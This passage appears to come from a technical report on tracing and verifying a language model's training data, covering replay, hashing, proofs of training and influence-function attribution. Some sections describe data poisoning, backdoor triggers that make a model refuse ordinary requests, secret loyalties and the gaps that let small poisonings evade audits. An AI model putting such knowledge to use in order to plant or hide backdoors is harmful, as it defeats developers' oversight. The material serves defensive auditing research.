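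The answer also depends on what "removing" means. If target 3 keeps its half weight after target 1 is gone, the final number is 1.3125, and removing target 1 lowers the result by 0.1875. Abdullah X (2025) uses this second rule in *Unlearning at Scale* and describes other rules as legitimate but different counterfactuals. In tests on a language model with 160 million parameters, X removed the same examples in three ways: giving them zero weight, dropping them from their batches, and repacking the remaining examples into new batches. Each method produced a different model. An auditor who asks what would have happened without the tutorial therefore has to specify what the developer would have done with its place in the batch.

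For a model with one parameter, like this one, a deletion carries forward from step to step as follows:

change after a step = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × change before it + direct effect of the deletion at that step

Curvature here is how quickly the gradient of the remaining data changes as the parameter changes. With target 3 at half weight, the curvature is 0.5. The deletion has no direct effect in the second step because the parameter was already at target 1. The change of −0.25 from the first step therefore becomes (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × −0.25 = −0.1875 after the second.

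Adding up recorded contributions means assuming that the factor in brackets is always 1. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) identifies this assumption in TracIn, a method that adds up gradient comparisons from different points in training, and derives the missing term. Small departures from 1 matter over a long run. After 5,000 steps, a factor of 0.999 leaves less than 1% of an early change, while a factor of 1.001 makes it almost 150 times larger. Neural networks have negative curvature in some directions, which makes the factor larger than 1 there. The paper also shows that two runs with slightly different data can drift so far apart that estimates based on small changes stop working.

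### Why a neural network depends on everything

A more basic problem with tracing provenance through a neural network is that, by the end of training, almost every parameter depends on the whole corpus. A row of text usually produces a gradient for almost every parameter, so after one step almost every parameter depends on every row in the batch. Each later step adds the rows of its own batch.

Some networks use only some of their parameters for each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one with 36 billion parameters that uses about 4.6 billion per token. A training row may therefore leave some parameters unchanged in one step, but it changes others, and those affect the gradients that the unchanged parameters receive later. The K2-Horizon models also used gradient clipping, which shrinks the entire update if it is too large. Whenever that happens, the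 change in every parameter depends on every row in the batch.

If an auditor asks which documents the assistant's unsafe recommendation depends on, database provenance will return the tutorial along with billions of unrelated pages. A polynomial would be no better, because it would multiply the symbols for all these documents together. Setting any one symbol to 0 would then delete the entire model, when leaving out that document would have given the developer a slightly different model.

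Provenance can still rule out some influences. A checkpoint saved halfway through training can't depend on documents the model saw only later. A developer can also use an approach called SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines them, so that each document affects only one model. But language models are usually single networks, so SISA rarely helps with them.

Recording the size of each contribution, as ProvQML does, would be more informative than listing the documents. But a gradient has one number for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, one document's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes. The gradients for ten billion documents would take up 140 exabytes, about 40 million times the size of the 3.5-terabyte corpus record estimated earlier.

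Even that record would not give the counterfactual effect. Mian Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, recorded 13 training runs of a small language model in detail and applied the same updates to the model in different states. An update's effect on the model's outputs depended on the model's state. Applying a fraction of an update didn't reliably predict the effect of the whole update, and in some cases the effect changed direction. These experiments were small, but their results are consistent with the two-target example.

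### What a step-by-step record is good for

If training is deterministic, a developer can recover the gradients without having stored them, by storing the order of the data, the random seeds, the learning rates and some checkpoints, then rerunning the relevant part. X's system writes a 32-byte entry for each small batch, plus a list of the examples in it. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the entries and lists took up 4.1 megabytes, while a single checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. Replaying the run on the same type of processor reproduced every parameter exactly. X tested only short runs on single processors, so this has yet to be shown for a large run spread over thousands of them.

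Replay can also produce a true counterfactual. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint before the tutorial's first appearance, gives the tutorial zero weight, and trains from there. How much training the developer repeats depends on when the tutorial first appears. If it occurs once, at a random point, the developer repeats half of the run on average. With three random appearances, the average rises to 75%, and with 20 it is about 95%. When X removed a random 5% of the examples from the 2.8-billion-parameter run, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.

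Developers already go back to earlier checkpoints when training becomes unstable. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM had about 20 sudden jumps in loss during training, and that its developers responded by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch that triggered the jump. Pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps.

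The batch is sometimes only part of the cause. Near step 199,555, that model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the team restarted from step 199,500, the loss kept jumping at almost the same place. When they went back to step 196,000, training passed that point without a jump. The later run probably used the same batches, and if so, the jump depended on the state of the model as well as the data.

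Restarts also complicate the record. In the first phase of pretraining, 69% of the jumps in loss occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded. A log of every step would include these stretches, so it would need to mark which steps led to the final model. Otherwise, an auditor might count an appearance of the tutorial that had no effect on that model.

Someone who discovers a planted document months later may also find that the nearest checkpoint is gone. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps for the long term. Restarting from one of these could mean repeating up to 168 billion tokens of training before reaching the document.

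Step records also help with attribution because they show when the model saw each example. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Jiachen Wang, 2024) proposes estimating the effect of removing an example from one particular step while keeping everything else in the same order. It found that examples near the beginning and end of training influenced the final model most.

Other methods calculate how a small change in each example's weight would affect the final result, including its effects through all later training steps. They work backwards through the model's earlier states, which would take far too much space to store in full. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) solves this by replaying short stretches of training from a few saved states. *MAGIC* (2025) uses the results to predict the effects of deleting training examples. Its predictions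 are almost perfect when 1% of the data is removed and less accurate at 20%, where the change is no longer small.

To connect such estimates to a supplier or website, the developer also has to know where each example came from. *Traceprop* (2026) describes software that records the source rows in the same pass that captures each gradient, so an auditor can add up the scores for each source table.

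## Proving that the record is complete and unaltered

A developer can edit a good record afterwards, leave things out of it, or copy a supplier's false statement into it. Suppose the company behind the coding assistant gives the auditor a corpus record with no trace of the tutorial. Before relying on it, the auditor would want evidence for four separate claims:

- The stored data hasn't changed since the company trained the model.
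- The company trained the model on this data.
- The company trained the model on nothing else.
- The origins stated in the record are true.

The table shows which claims each main method can support. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs.

| Method | Data unchanged | Model trained on it | Trained on nothing else | Origins true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
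| Hash published in advance | Yes, since publication | No | No | No |
| Signed log | Yes, for data whose hash is in the log | No, only that someone said so | No | No, only who stated them |
| Rerunning parts of training | Only with a published hash | Yes, for the parts rerun | Only if the additions are large | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Only with a published hash | Yes, for fine-tuning | Yes, for fine-tuning | No |

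### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the company publishes the hash of its corpus before training, anyone who later hashes the corpus again will notice a change. Cryptographers call a value published for this purpose a commitment.

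With a single hash for the whole corpus, an auditor who wanted to check one document would have to process all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four documents, where H is the hash function and h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the documents:

left = H(h₁, h₂)

right = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(left, right)

The company publishes only the root. To prove that the tutorial is the third document, the company gives the auditor h₄ and "left". The auditor hashes the tutorial to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get "right", then combines "left" with "right" and checks that the result equals the published root.

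Each doubling of the corpus adds only one hash to this proof. A hash tree over ten billion documents needs 34 levels, because ten billion is between 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) and 2³⁴ (about 17 billion). The proof therefore contains 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1.1 kilobytes in total.

Proving that the tutorial is absent is harder. If the company sorts the documents by hash, it can show the auditor two adjacent hashes that the tutorial's hash would fall between. But this works only if the whole tree is sorted, and the auditor needs the full list of hashes to check that, which is 320 gigabytes for ten billion documents. Even then, the proof rules out only exact copies. A copy of the tutorial with one extra space has an unrelated hash, so the auditor still has to search the text for near copies.

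If the company hashes only the text of each example, it can change the stated licence later without anyone noticing. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, hash each example together with its source, its licence and the version of the code that processed it. In their protocol, an outside party can record the root and hashes of the starting model and training settings before training starts.

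None of this proves that the finished model was trained on the recorded data. The company could commit to a clean corpus and then train on a different one.

### Logs that are hard to rewrite

A corpus goes through many versions, so an auditor may also want to know who changed it and when. In an append-only log, people can add entries but not alter old ones. One way to enforce this is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

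new hash = H(new entry, previous hash)

Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Whoever adds an entry also signs it with a private key, so others can check who wrote it. Someone who controlled the whole log and its keys could still rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it, so an outsider should regularly receive the latest hash. An auditor who holds last Monday's hash can detect changes to anything written before then.

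Ojewale and colleagues want such logs to connect the records of different organisations, because a company that fine-tunes a model often got it from another developer. In one of their examples, a bank investigating a complaint about its mortgage chatbot needs to know which version of the model was running and who approved it. In many companies, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

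*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, also recommends that developers keep data on write-once drives, require more than one person to approve a change to a dataset, and regularly rehash the data. It advises them to plant known malicious samples to check that their filters still work, because an attacker might replace a filter with a weaker one.

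A log can be unaltered and still be incomplete. If an employee copies an extra file straight to the training cluster without logging it, every hash and signature in the log will still be valid. To find the file, an auditor has to compare the log with the training run itself.

### Rerunning parts of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem of proving which data produced a model, and proposed a practical way to check a developer's answer. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data that supposedly came next, and measures how far the result is from the next reported checkpoint:

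error = distance between the rerun and reported checkpoints ÷ average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint

This rerunning step came from earlier work on proving that someone had trained a model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues looked for less demanding tests that could show which segments to rerun. Their main test relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the effect for each segment was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after it, and then faded.

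The researchers then faked training records in several ways. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the parameters changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of text from the first run. They tried to hide this change with artificial checkpoints made by averaging real ones, but this failed because the artificial checkpoints hadn't memorized the text they were supposed to have just been trained on. The test could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data, while examining only 1% of the examples.

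Undeclared data is harder to detect because the auditor doesn't know what text to test. Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more web text or 5% more data, all of it GitHub code, to one training segment. The memorization test didn't detect the addition, but the parameters had changed more than usual during that segment, and rerunning it exposed the extra data.

A dishonest developer might also look for a different, harmless-looking dataset that would lead to the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from the data:

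seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(last document), a random number)

Changing one character of one document then gives different starting parameters and a completely different data order, which won't match the saved checkpoints.

The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any reruns. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions or backdoors. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor reruns ten at random. The auditor has about a 97% chance of choosing at least one altered segment if the developer added data to 300 of them, but only a 1% chance if the developer added data to one. Small additions matter because, according to research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated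 during training.

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method that tries to catch backdoors by checking individual steps during training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces the scores for the next token. After the developer trains on a batch, the auditor repeats the step from the same starting point but updates only the last layer or the last few. This can take as little as a third of the time of a full training step.

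Tests of the method used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The simulated attacker declared a clean batch but poisoned part of it, for instance to make the model refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger. Poisoning 10% of the batch made the models refuse 16% to 56% of such requests, depending on the model. Checking only the last layer revealed this much poisoning in three of the four models. For the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the last layer gave a clear signal only when half the batch was poisoned, but checking a few more layers made detection easier. The method also caught an attacker who ran up to three secret extra training steps.

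These results cover only fine-tuning, and one tutorial would make up far less than 10% of a pretraining batch. Checking every step would also increase the compute needed for training by a third or more. An auditor could check random steps instead, but would probably miss an attack confined to a few steps.

Rerunning also can't detect poison in the declared data. If the company trained on the tutorial without knowing it was harmful, and declared it, the rerun will match and the check will pass.

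### Why two machines can disagree

Even an honest developer and an honest auditor may get different results. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of operations affects the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different types of GPU, the processors used for most AI training, add numbers in different orders, and the small differences can grow over many steps. An auditor therefore has to tolerate some error, which could let a dishonest developer hide a small addition to the training data.

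X avoided the problem in the replay experiments described earlier by using the same type of processor. Seddik and colleagues also assume identical hardware, but an outside auditor may not have it.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to get matching results from different GPUs. The developer and the auditor both calculate with extra precision and round regularly, which removes most of the differences. But two nearly equal numbers can still round in opposite directions. If the developer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

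The auditor should copy the developer's rounding direction only for values close to a rounding boundary, so the log covers only those values. Elsewhere, copying can cause errors. If the developer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, but the auditor gets 1.9999, copying "down" would give the auditor 1. An auditor who can reproduce every value exactly needs no tolerance and can detect even one undeclared document, but only by choosing to rerun the step that used it.

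### Zero-knowledge proofs

To rerun training, an auditor needs the training data and the model, which many companies want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a training step correctly without revealing either.

The company commits to the data, the parameters and the intermediate results, and writes the step as a large set of equations. The auditor then sends random challenges. If any equation is false, the company has only a negligible chance of answering all of them consistently. For the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, a procedure called sumcheck can verify a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds. For functions that are hard to write as simple arithmetic, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

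The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original model fixed and training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. In tests on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one update on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and calculating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

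Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that such a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. In their tests of the same software, proving one step for a model with 13 billion parameters and an input of 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. If the same ratio held for a full training run, proving the 56 days of training behind Olmo 3's largest reasoning model would take about 150 years on the same hardware.

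Akgül and colleagues report faster proofs, of 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step depending on the size of the adapter, but they don't give the size of the underlying model, so the two systems are hard to compare. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Their software can combine those 10,000 proofs into one in about nine minutes. The final proof for a whole run is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second. The simplified arithmetic needed for the proofs made the models' predictions slightly worse.

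Each of these proofs links the hash of the model before a step to its hash afterwards. If every step has a proof, the company can't insert an undeclared update between the starting model and the finished one. The proofs are much stronger evidence than a few random reruns that the company used no other data, but they cover only fine-tuning. If the unsafe recommendation came from pretraining, they wouldn't help the auditor find the cause.

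Proofs of ordinary training exist only for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image recognition network. The paper's own method leaves training out of the proof. The company commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the company proves the model's loss on that text. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

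An auditor could use such a proof to establish how likely the assistant is to recommend the flawed release, without seeing the model's parameters. The proof wouldn't show which training data caused this behaviour. The auditor could also ask for the loss on the tutorial, but a low loss is weak evidence that the company trained on it, as the membership tests showed.

Trusted hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. Some processors have a protected area that can sign a statement about which program ran there. Akgül and colleagues used such an area to run the part of their software that selects and records training data, and this added 3% to 6% to the running time. But as Xia and colleagues point out, the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

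### Valid proofs of false origins

Suppose a supplier sells the company 50,000 coding answers and says that human programmers wrote them, but a language model did. The company hashes each answer with its label, logs the purchase and proves every fine-tuning step. All the checks will pass even though the label is false. Cryptographic methods cannot fix this, because they only show that the company used the label it recorded.

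The same problem affects rules about what a developer may train on. In one test, Akgül and colleagues proved that medical examples made up no more than 5% of the data in each pass through the dataset. Their software counts only examples labelled "medical", so it misses any medical examples with the wrong label.

A supplier that signs its statement can't easily deny having made it, which may discourage lying and helps establish who is responsible. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into better ways for suppliers to vouch for their data, such as records of everyone who has handled it.

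Otherwise, an auditor needs independent evidence. This might be a copy of the tutorial in Common Crawl from the same month or, for text from another model, the logs of the company that ran that model.

### Whether to build this now

The strongest case for recording everything comes from people worried about secret loyalties, where an attacker trains a model to serve a particular person or group without anyone else knowing. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, sets out three levels of protection:

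- **Plan A:** The company tests its finished models for hidden behaviour, prevents anyone from secretly replacing a widely used model or its instructions, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way.
- **Plan B:** The company does the same testing and prevents replacement, but doesn't track all the data.
- **Plan C:** The company only tests its finished models.

The note's guess in January 2026 was that frontier companies were at Plan C, but it gives no evidence from inside those companies.

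The argument for Plan A is that tracking the training data makes it harder to add poisoned data unnoticed. It also lets the company filter the data before training and search it afterwards if a test finds something suspicious. According to the note, Plan B will probably be inadequate in the long run, because the company would have to find a hidden behaviour without knowing what data might have caused it. Plan A isn't a complete defence, because someone with access to a partly trained model might use it to design harmless-looking data that changes the model's behaviour. The note therefore suggests treating data generated during training with extra caution.

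Forethought thinks these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It argues for starting research early, partly because companies may need a long time to build the tracking systems. But it also considers Plan A more likely than not by the time the danger is serious, since AI could speed up the engineering. A company might take that as a reason to wait, but capable systems could arrive before the tracking is built. Forethought considers Plan B the most likely outcome if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

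Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their proposed measures would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption. For example, dividing knowledge of the data filters between teams makes it harder for an insider to defeat them all, but it could make the filters worse.

Storage is another problem. Banerjee and Aarne expect major bottlenecks from storing a full history, which could include the parameters, gradients, optimizer values (running averages that help set the size of each update) and data for every training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the parameters and gradients alone would take 28 gigabytes per step at two bytes per number. Over 100,000 steps that comes to 2.8 petabytes, 800 times the size of the corpus record estimated earlier. If training is exactly repeatable, however, the developer can recalculate most of this history by replaying the run, as X did.

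It therefore makes sense to start with the steps that take little work and can't be done later. Software can hash documents, extend a log and save random seeds with little extra effort from researchers. Hashes need to be published early because one published today can't show that the data was the same last year. Reruns and zero-knowledge proofs can wait until someone has a reason to pay for them, provided the developer has kept the data, settings and checkpoints they require.

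## Estimating which training data shaped a behaviour

Even if the company proves that it trained its coding assistant on the tutorial, the auditor won't know whether the tutorial contributed to the unsafe recommendation. Training data attribution methods estimate whether it did, usually without retraining the model.

### The ideal experiment

The ideal experiment is to retrain the model without the tutorial and compare the two models. Let f be the quantity the auditor cares about, such as the log probability that the assistant recommends the flawed release. The change in f after removing a single example is that example's leave-one-out effect. If removing the tutorial lowers f, the tutorial made the recommendation more likely.

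Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained up to 100 models on each subset of the data they tested, to average out the random choices in training (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*). Retraining this many times is feasible only for small models or short training runs. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model took 56 days to train. Retraining it once for each of ten billion documents, leaving out that document each time, would take about 1.5 billion years if the runs were done one after another.

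The experiment is sometimes practical for an auditor who already suspects a particular group of documents, especially if the developer used the group only in fine-tuning. Attribution is most useful earlier, for deciding which documents to suspect.

### The influence function

Statisticians have long had a shortcut for simple models, the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to deep learning. Instead of removing an example, the method changes its weight by a tiny amount, works out how the trained parameters would respond, and extrapolates to full removal. The derivation uses these symbols:

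- θ is the list of the model's parameters, and θ̂ is the list that minimises the training loss.
- n is the number of training examples, and z is the example to remove.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on z, and J(θ) is the average loss over all n examples.
- ε is a small extra weight on z.
- ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters.
- H is the Hessian of J at θ̂, a table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry shows how the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter changes, so H is the many-parameter version of curvature. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, undoes multiplication by H.

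The derivation then goes as follows:

1. With the extra weight, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Call the result θ(ε). Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n removes z completely.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.
4. Solving for the response of the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
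5. Removal means multiplying this rate by −1/n, so the parameters change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
6. To get the change in f, take the dot product with the gradient of f, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient on z shows which way the parameters will move once z is removed. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training data. If moving the parameters in some direction would barely raise the loss on the other examples, removing z can move them a long way in that direction. The gradient of f converts this movement into a change in behaviour.

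An auditor can compute H⁻¹ ∇f once for each behaviour, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. This is faster than applying H⁻¹ to every training example's gradient.

### Three targets

For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, and three training targets, 1, 1 and 4. The loss on each target is half its squared distance from θ, so the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 2. Without the 4, θ̂ would be 1.

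The influence function gives a different answer. At θ = 2, the gradient of the loss on the target 4 is 2 − 4 = −2. The curvature of each loss is 1, so the average curvature H is also 1. The estimate is

change in θ ≈ (1/3) × (1/1) × (−2) = −0.67

which puts the new parameter at 1.33 instead of 1.

The estimate is accurate for small changes in weight and gets worse as the change grows:

| Weight left on the target 4 | True result | Influence estimate |
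|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| None | 1 | 1.33 |

The error arises because the formula accounts for losing the 4's pull on θ but still includes its curvature, which is its share of the resistance to change. The two remaining examples supply only 2/3 of the total curvature, so dividing by 2/3 instead of 1 gives the exact change, −1.

In this model, the estimate falls short by the fraction of the data removed, which is a third here and would be 0.1% for one example in a thousand. This particular error would be negligible for one tutorial among billions of documents, but it could be serious for a website or purchased dataset that made up a fifth of the training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a document, changing its weight slightly, and replacing part of the data mix are different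 interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't automatically apply to another.

The formula works well for simple models with many examples. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to recognise handwritten digits, then removed each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one misclassified image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

### Why neural networks strain the derivation

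The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neural networks usually break both assumptions:

- **No unique optimum.** Many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well. In some directions the curvature is then zero, and H has no inverse.
- **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. The gradient isn't zero there, so further training would change the model even if nobody removed anything. The curvature can also be negative.
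- **Random seeds.** A model retrained from a new random start may end up far from the original, whereas the formula describes only small movements around the original.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Researchers usually replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters, and so never has negative curvature for the usual losses. The term λI adds a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. Damping also shrinks the estimated change. With λ = 0.5, the three-target estimate would move from 1.33 to 1.56, further from the true answer of 1.

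*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. The two ordinary approximation errors, from extrapolating along a straight line and from calculating the inverse Hessian imprecisely, were small. Most of the gap came from starting at the trained parameters instead of a fresh random start, from damping, and from unfinished training.

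Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula was accurately answering a different question, whose answer they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it, start with the finished model and look for parameters that minimise

change in predictions on the training data − (1/n) × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the old parameters

The middle term rewards the model for getting worse at z. The other two keep its predictions and parameters close to what they were. (The "change in predictions" is a Bregman divergence, a measure of mismatch derived from the loss.)

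Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates on handwritten digits with measured changes in test loss after deleting single examples. For a small fully connected network, the correlation was −0.55 with retraining from the original starting point and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" argues that the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is sometimes more useful than retraining, because retraining an unfinished model mixes up the effect of deleting data with the effect of training for longer. The PBRF is good enough for many tasks, such as finding mislabelled examples. But it describes a small adjustment to the existing assistant, so a high influence score doesn't establish that the assistant would never have learned to recommend the flawed release without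 a certain supplier's data.

### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the curvature matrix H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used methods that repeatedly multiply a gradient by H without writing H out in full. These methods can take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as calculating a gradient, and they have to start again for every new behaviour.

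In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the curvature of the loss with a method called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's curvature from two tables that are much smaller than the full curvature matrix. One table describes the values that enter the layer, and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC uses these tables to find the layer's main directions of curvature, then measures the curvature along each one.

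For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers, three times as many as the layer has parameters. Fitting them takes a lot of computation, but the developer needs to do it only once per model.

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much computation. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the older iterative method did, and was far faster for studying several behaviours. Both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. On a language model with 810 million parameters, the training passages selected by the plain dot product had no noticeable relation to the text under study.

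### Following the training path

Another approach avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum by looking at what happened during training. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, asks how much the loss on a test example changed each time training used z. For plain gradient descent, one step changes it by about

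−(learning rate) × (gradient on the test example · gradient on z)

If the loss gradients for a training example z and a test example point in similar directions, training on z lowers the loss on the test example. TracIn adds up these effects over training.

Measuring the loss before and after each step would avoid the need for gradients, but it would require training on one example at a time, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. With a batch of 256, gradients can separate the examples that helped from those that made the prediction worse, which the loss measurement can't do. Calculating gradients at every step would take a lot of compute, so the practical version of TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints.

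TracIn does not account for how later training changes each contribution. Unrolled differentiation does, by tracing a small change through every later step, as in the two-target model earlier. The exact calculation requires the model's parameters at each step. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) uses only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments). It divides training into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature behave in roughly the same way throughout each segment.

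A single direction in parameter space shows how these methods are related. Suppose an example contributes the same small gradient g at each of K steps, the learning rate is η, and the curvature is c. Carrying the effect of its removal through all K steps gives

change = g × (1 − (1 − ηc)ᴷ) ÷ c

With η = 0.001 and K = 10,000, the methods give these answers:

| Curvature c | Adding up gradients, as in TracIn | Influence function without damping | Unrolled training |
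|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10g | g | g |
| 0.0001 | 10g | 10,000g | 10g |

The influence function is accurate where the curvature is high, because training has had time to settle there. Where the curvature is low, training has barely begun to settle, so adding up gradients gives the right answer. The undamped influence function overestimates the change there a thousandfold because it assumes that training would continue to the minimum. Damping of 0.1 would bring its estimates to about 0.9g where the curvature is high and 10g where it is low, which helps to explain why damped formulas can work on models that haven't finished training.

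SOURCE can also handle training in several stages. Suppose the tutorial was in the assistant's pretraining data and the company later fine-tuned the assistant on carefully written answers. An ordinary influence function treats all the data as one pool and assumes the final parameters are optimal for both stages. SOURCE can instead give each stage its own segment.

*MAGIC* calculates the derivative through the whole training run without SOURCE's assumptions. Most methods estimate the average effect of data over many random seeds, but MAGIC keeps the starting parameters and data order fixed and estimates how one particular model would have differed if its training data had been different. An auditor investigating a deployed assistant probably wants this estimate. Repeating MAGIC with several seeds gives the average, which is probably more useful to a developer choosing data for the next model.

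One MAGIC calculation scores every training example for one test output, and the developer can add up the scores of any subset to predict how removing it would affect that output. The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as the original training and must be repeated for each further output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the method to many outputs at once.

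MAGIC also needs training to be "smooth", meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training setups aren't smooth. Starting the analysis a few hundred steps into the run often fixes this, but the method then can't estimate the effect of data used in those first steps.

Most path-based methods also assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. With this version, the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects of removing examples rose from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained at a low learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at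 a learning rate 12 times higher.

### Learning from many retrained models

If a developer can afford many training runs, it can estimate effects without any assumptions about curvature. A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. The developer trains models on many random subsets, records f for each, and fits

f ≈ constant + the sum of the weights of the examples included

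Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training targets, and we train it only on pairs drawn from the targets 1, 1 and 4. It predicts 1 when trained on the two 1s and 2.5 when trained on either mixed pair. A datamodel with a weight of 0.5 for each 1, a weight of 2 for the 4 and no constant fits these results perfectly. But it gives 3 for the full set, when the correct result is 2. Datamodels are therefore most reliable for training sets of about the same size as the ones used to fit them.

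TRAK is designed to get similar information with far less training. It treats a trained network as approximately linear, with each example's gradient as the input, so that it can calculate the weights with a formula. It needs a gradient for every training example from each model or checkpoint that it averages over. It stores these as gradient sketches, which are short lists of numbers that stand in for the full gradients.

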